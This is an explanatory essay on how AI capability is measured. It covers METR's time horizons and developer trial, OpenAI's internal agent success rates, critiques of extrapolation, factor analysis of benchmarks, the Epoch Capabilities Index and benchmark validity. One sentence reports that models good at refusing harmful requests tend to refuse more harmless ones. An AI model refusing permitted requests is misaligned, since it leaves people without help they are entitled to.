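Some weaknesses appear only when a model has to decide what is worth doing. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

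METR (2026) included tests of open-ended research and of reasoning about conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. The November update went further in the same direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure.

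Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and that some of the abilities it measured kept growing exponentially. Models were weaker at work that called for judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, but the staff considered none of the designs useful.

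Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is compatible with the harsher verdict if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough to use, or if that verdict mostly concerns older models. Either way, the models improved a lot in a year at something that nobody can score automatically, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

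### Developers who thought they were faster

Time horizons measure what a model does alone, but most people use AI as an assistant. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of experienced software developers working with and without access to AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them faster.

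This result is consistent with the horizons of about an hour that METR measured for models of the time. The developers knew their projects well, like the maintainers who finished METR's coding jobs many times faster than contractors did. Explaining tasks to an assistant that works at a newcomer's level, and checking its work, can easily take such a person more time than the assistant saves. The trial is poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Its more lasting lesson is that people who have just done the work can misjudge even whether AI helped.

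METR has had trouble with measurement in its 2026 follow-up. Such trials get harder as developers come to depend on AI, because those who expect the largest benefit have the most reason to avoid tasks they might have to do without it. That would make AI look less helpful than it is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions an alternative, in which software analyses records of coding agents' work and estimates the time saved. But this requires guessing how long the work would have taken without AI, which a randomised trial measures.

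### Real tasks inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its own staff's use of AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), a difference that a single average would hide. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on the tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to verify.

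Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that were a few days long. The two reports are compatible, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon, as the flatter curve in the table predicts.

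### Naam's factor of 33

METR's graph has greatly influenced forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast scenario AI 2027, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the new data from OpenAI and Google show such extrapolations are badly misleading.

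Naam converts a model's rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, into the time horizon that METR would be expected to measure. At 80% success, this horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI's models achieve on OpenAI's internal tasks, and 41 times the equivalent for Google. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are further off, at 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

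Under METR's formula, an 80% horizon of twelve minutes can be consistent with finishing nearly half of all tasks of two to four hours, though the two figures seem to conflict. If they describe similar tasks, they imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 had a similar ratio on METR's own tasks. The internal horizon therefore depends heavily on the chosen success rate, and Naam's headline comparison uses the stricter 80% rate.

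The first of three objections Naam lists to the argument is that the ECI might not be the right measure. It estimates a time horizon indirectly, and the conversion has to extend past the range in which METR's measurements are reliable. The index may have exaggerated the gap, but the gap also appears in direct measurements. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour in early 2026, about five times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Newer models would presumably do better on METR's tasks, which would widen the gap.

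Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the lead would have to be very large to explain the 33-fold ratio, which is about five doublings. Five doublings take 22 months at 131 days each, or 15 months at 89. The ratio is also matched to the models behind the internal data, so a rival's better model can't explain it. Anthropic's lead could matter more for the larger ratios, which use the best models available.

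The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or leave out information that nobody could guess. If 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length, the earlier model, with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1, must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks (0.80/0.85) to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 7.5, while its 50% horizon drops only from 120 minutes to 84. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

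An employer might argue that unclear requests are part of ordinary work and that a good employee would ask a question instead of failing. That is a fair reason to use the internal figure when deciding what to delegate, but it doesn't justify comparing the figure with METR's, because METR chose tasks that people could complete and took its times from successful attempts.

The two measures may also be based on different people's hours. METR's are mostly those of contractors new to the project, while OpenAI's and Google's task lengths may reflect how long their own experienced staff would need. If so, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to between 1.8 and 6.6. A fourfold effect from impossible tasks, as in the example, could account for the rest.

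Naam is therefore right that nobody should read an extrapolated horizon as the length of job an AI company can give a model. METR had already cautioned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean eight hours of an experienced professional's work. But the factor of 33 is only weak evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks, or that models are 33 times less capable than their test results suggest.

Naam's claim about growth may be more important. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, as one would expect if gains on clean tasks carried over poorly to real work. But four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work and succeeding more often. If staff give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the internal horizon can stay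 flat while ability rises. OpenAI could test this by keeping a sample of June's tasks, timing some of its researchers on them, and running each new model on the same sample.

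## What many tests together measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to compare test results with office work, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. Combining tests reduces the effect of faults in any single one. For example, a model that has memorised one test gains little on an average of forty, but averaging doesn't remove faults that the tests share.

Suppose each test misjudges a model by a typical error s, and the errors on any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The average of k tests then has a typical error of

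s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If each test's typical error (s) is 6 points and the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging nine tests cuts the error to 2 points. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the average is still off by about 4.5 points, and adding more tests cannot bring that below 4.2. A leak or a faulty grader usually affects one test, so its effect shrinks in the average. But if a developer trains a model for every popular test, all the model's scores rise together, and averaging doesn't remove the inflation.

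### Finding a common factor

An average also assumes that the tests measure the same thing. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests. The table gives invented scores for five models.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| D | 60% | 70% | 50% |
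| E | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and coding and science have a correlation of 0.7. Factor analysis supposes that a single hidden quantity, the common factor, lies behind all three:

score = loading × factor + error

Here the scores and the factor are in standard units, and a test's loading is how closely it follows the factor. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. With loadings m, c and s for mathematics, coding and science,

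m × c = 0.8, m × s = 0.8, c × s = 0.7

which gives m = 0.96 and c = s = 0.84. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. That is 91% for mathematics and 70% for each of the others, or 77% on average. With more tests there is rarely an exact solution, so a computer finds the closest fit and adds further factors if one isn't enough.

The method then scores each model, giving more weight to tests with high loadings. Mathematics counts four times as much as either other test here, so model B scores higher than model A despite a lower plain average (33% against 37%). This weighting can mislead, because a test gets more weight when its results agree with those of the other tests. If developers had trained for every test but one, the results of that test would probably agree least with the rest, and it would get the least weight.

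### Comparing models that took different tests

Few models take every test, so an index has to deal with missing scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index, which estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. When α is 1, a model scores 50% if its ability equals the test's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher.

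Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test and model Y scores 73%, which puts Y one unit above X. On a harder test Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is one unit above Y. Z is therefore two units above X and should score 88% on the easy test, which it never took. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using a computer to find the values that best fit 1,324 observed scores.

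Only differences in ability are meaningful here, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the calculation that estimates uncertainty better.

Epoch AI considers a ten-point gain equally impressive, in theory, anywhere on its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against this that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. The formula treats a rise in a test score from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%, but nobody has shown that both require the same gain in ability. The order of the models depends less on these assumptions. Similarly, image models kept their order on a new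 ImageNet test, though all their scores fell.

The index also inherits some faults from its data. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluation in academic papers, the index uses a model's best score on each benchmark across all the settings people tried, which favours models tested in more ways. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report flattering results, and adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect. Epoch AI also has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

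### One large factor in most datasets

In people, the largest factor in a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). This share is often larger in language models. The table includes Krakauer's result and one from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). It also includes two earlier results, one by Ruan and colleagues and one by Ilić and Gignac, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes.

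| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses only benchmarks from 2023 onwards, puts the share at about half.

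Tests of supposedly different abilities also rank models similarly. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they did with each other.

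A test's name can therefore be a poor guide to what it measures. One question from BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model can get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

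Scores on different tests don't always rise together, though. In the same data, models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they answer harmless ones.

### Explaining the factor

The simplest explanation is that models differ in a general ability that helps with nearly everything. Epoch AI points out that early language models, trained only to predict web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Its index also predicts results on a measure it doesn't include. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to METR's time horizons for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, more than most single benchmarks did. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

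But newer models have longer time horizons and higher scores on almost everything, so some of this agreement would appear even if the abilities were unrelated. Epoch AI gives the same warning about correlations between benchmarks when the data span many years. Krakauer tried to limit the problem by comparing models from the same period. On four tests, the largest factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, which is hard to explain by release dates alone. The figure was only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised, but four models are too few to establish this. With so few, the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

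Shared training data is another possible cause. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that absorbs more of it may score higher on many tests at once. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores are better described as measuring achievement than intelligence, which fits Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

Some of the agreement between tests comes from how they work. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did.

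When interpreting an index, the most important alternative to a single underlying ability is that developers deliberately improve many separate ones. Epoch AI describes a "contingent" world in which developers work on each ability because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same there as in a "deep" world with a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's data offers one clue, a smaller second factor that favours computer-use and other agent tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this factor and GPT-5 lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't automatically made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent view, since the second factor was barely distinguishable from noise.

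More recent results are similarly uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed 164 to 167 on software.

The two views differ most about tasks that nobody has trained a model for. A high index is good evidence that a model will cope with these tasks if there is one underlying ability, but much weaker evidence if developers have raised each ability separately. Epoch AI suggests trying an uncontaminated test of something unusual, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data they can't see. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, models that did well on most other tests scored near zero on it, which fits the contingent view. But its designers had chosen tasks that models found hard, so these scores don't show which view is right.

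### Taking out model size

Larger models tend to score higher on everything, so the common factor could be little more than size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis by Ryan Othniel Kearns, examines this with 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Size, measured by number of parameters, explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

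Kearns then built size into the calculation:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error

Here w is the effect of size on a given ability, and the remainder is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns also replaced each score B with a rescaled version of log((B − c)/(1 − B)), where c is the score expected from guessing. This stretches differences near the bottom and top of the range, where a point is harder to gain.

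With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The largest was most strongly linked to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks such as understanding sarcasm and everyday causes, and the smallest to keeping track of objects through several steps. Kearns concluded that the single general factor was an illusion created by model size.

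The results don't support that conclusion. Stretching the scores without adding size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the stretching, not size, broke up the factor. The new factors also still correlated with size. A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average rank correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but not most of it.

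Kearns's method predicted scores on left-out tests with a smaller average error than Ruan and colleagues' method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Many of the 4,395 models may also be closely related. Ilić and Gignac narrowed a set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard project to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

If larger networks learn more, size may also be a cause of ability rather than a competing explanation for the scores. Subtracting its effect would then be like comparing pianists after subtracting the benefit of practice.

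### Whether private tests last longer

None of these calculations can remove inflation that affects every test. Comparing public tests with private ones is a more direct way to check for it. If contamination were the main cause of rising scores, the best models should reach the ceiling on public tests well before they reach it on private ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no such difference, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

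A benchmark's age and size were better predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Tests with more questions were saturated less often, partly because they can detect smaller differences. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

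This is only weak evidence against contamination as the main cause. Even if private tests became saturated half as often as public ones, about 24% of the time instead of 48%, a sample of four private tests would still include two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time, making the two groups look alike. The study also measured how closely the top five models' scores bunch together rather than how fast scores rose, and scores can bunch together at a low level.

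Even with hundreds of private tests, the comparison couldn't rule out training on the test task, since keeping the questions secret doesn't hide their format or subject. If private and public tests saturated at the same rate, that would mean leaked answers weren't driving the scores, but it wouldn't show how far the skill extends beyond that kind of question.

### How 445 benchmarks defined their subject

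An index also depends on how well its tests are designed. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, recording what each one claimed to measure and how. The papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure in 78.2% of cases. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

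Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers had to work out for themselves whether a gap between two models' scores could be due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review also found that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some of their data from earlier ones. Wrong answers and leaked questions can therefore pass from one test to the next, and averaging scores doesn't remove errors that the tests share.

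These percentages depend on judgement. Two reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That leaves more doubt about whether a definition is contested than about whether a paper reports a statistical test.

### Profiles in place of one number

The ADeLe Team, a research group, argues that relying on aggregate scores means assuming that a model will face the same conditions in use as in the test. That assumption was reasonable for programs that did one task, but people use language models for almost anything. The group wants to replace aggregate scores with ability profiles, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out.

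The method uses 18 scales, each with written rules for judging how much of a given ability or type of knowledge a question requires. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, lists most of them, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o, a language model, rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. Comparing a model's successes and failures at different levels of a scale then gives its ability on that scale.

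Suppose a model can usually handle level 4 in quantitative reasoning but only level 2 in knowledge of natural science. It will probably fail a chemistry calculation that needs level 3 reasoning and level 4 knowledge. Its average score on science tests might not show this weakness if most of the questions required little knowledge. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from the demand ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on a new question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that these predictions work well even for benchmarks the assessor wasn't trained on. The ratings can also show that a test presented as a reasoning test mostly requires knowledge.

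Leaked answers can distort a profile too, because a model that has memorised the answer to a level 5 question appears to have level 5 ability. But the profile could make a leak easier to notice. If a model fails level 3 questions on new tests but passes level 5 questions on an old one, it may well have trained on the old test. Profiles can also be wrong because a language model rates the questions, and it can misjudge what a question requires.

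If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, the 18 numbers will mostly rise and fall together, and a profile will give much the same ranking as an index. A profile is more useful for choosing a model for a particular job, especially when two models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have similar overall scores but different strengths.
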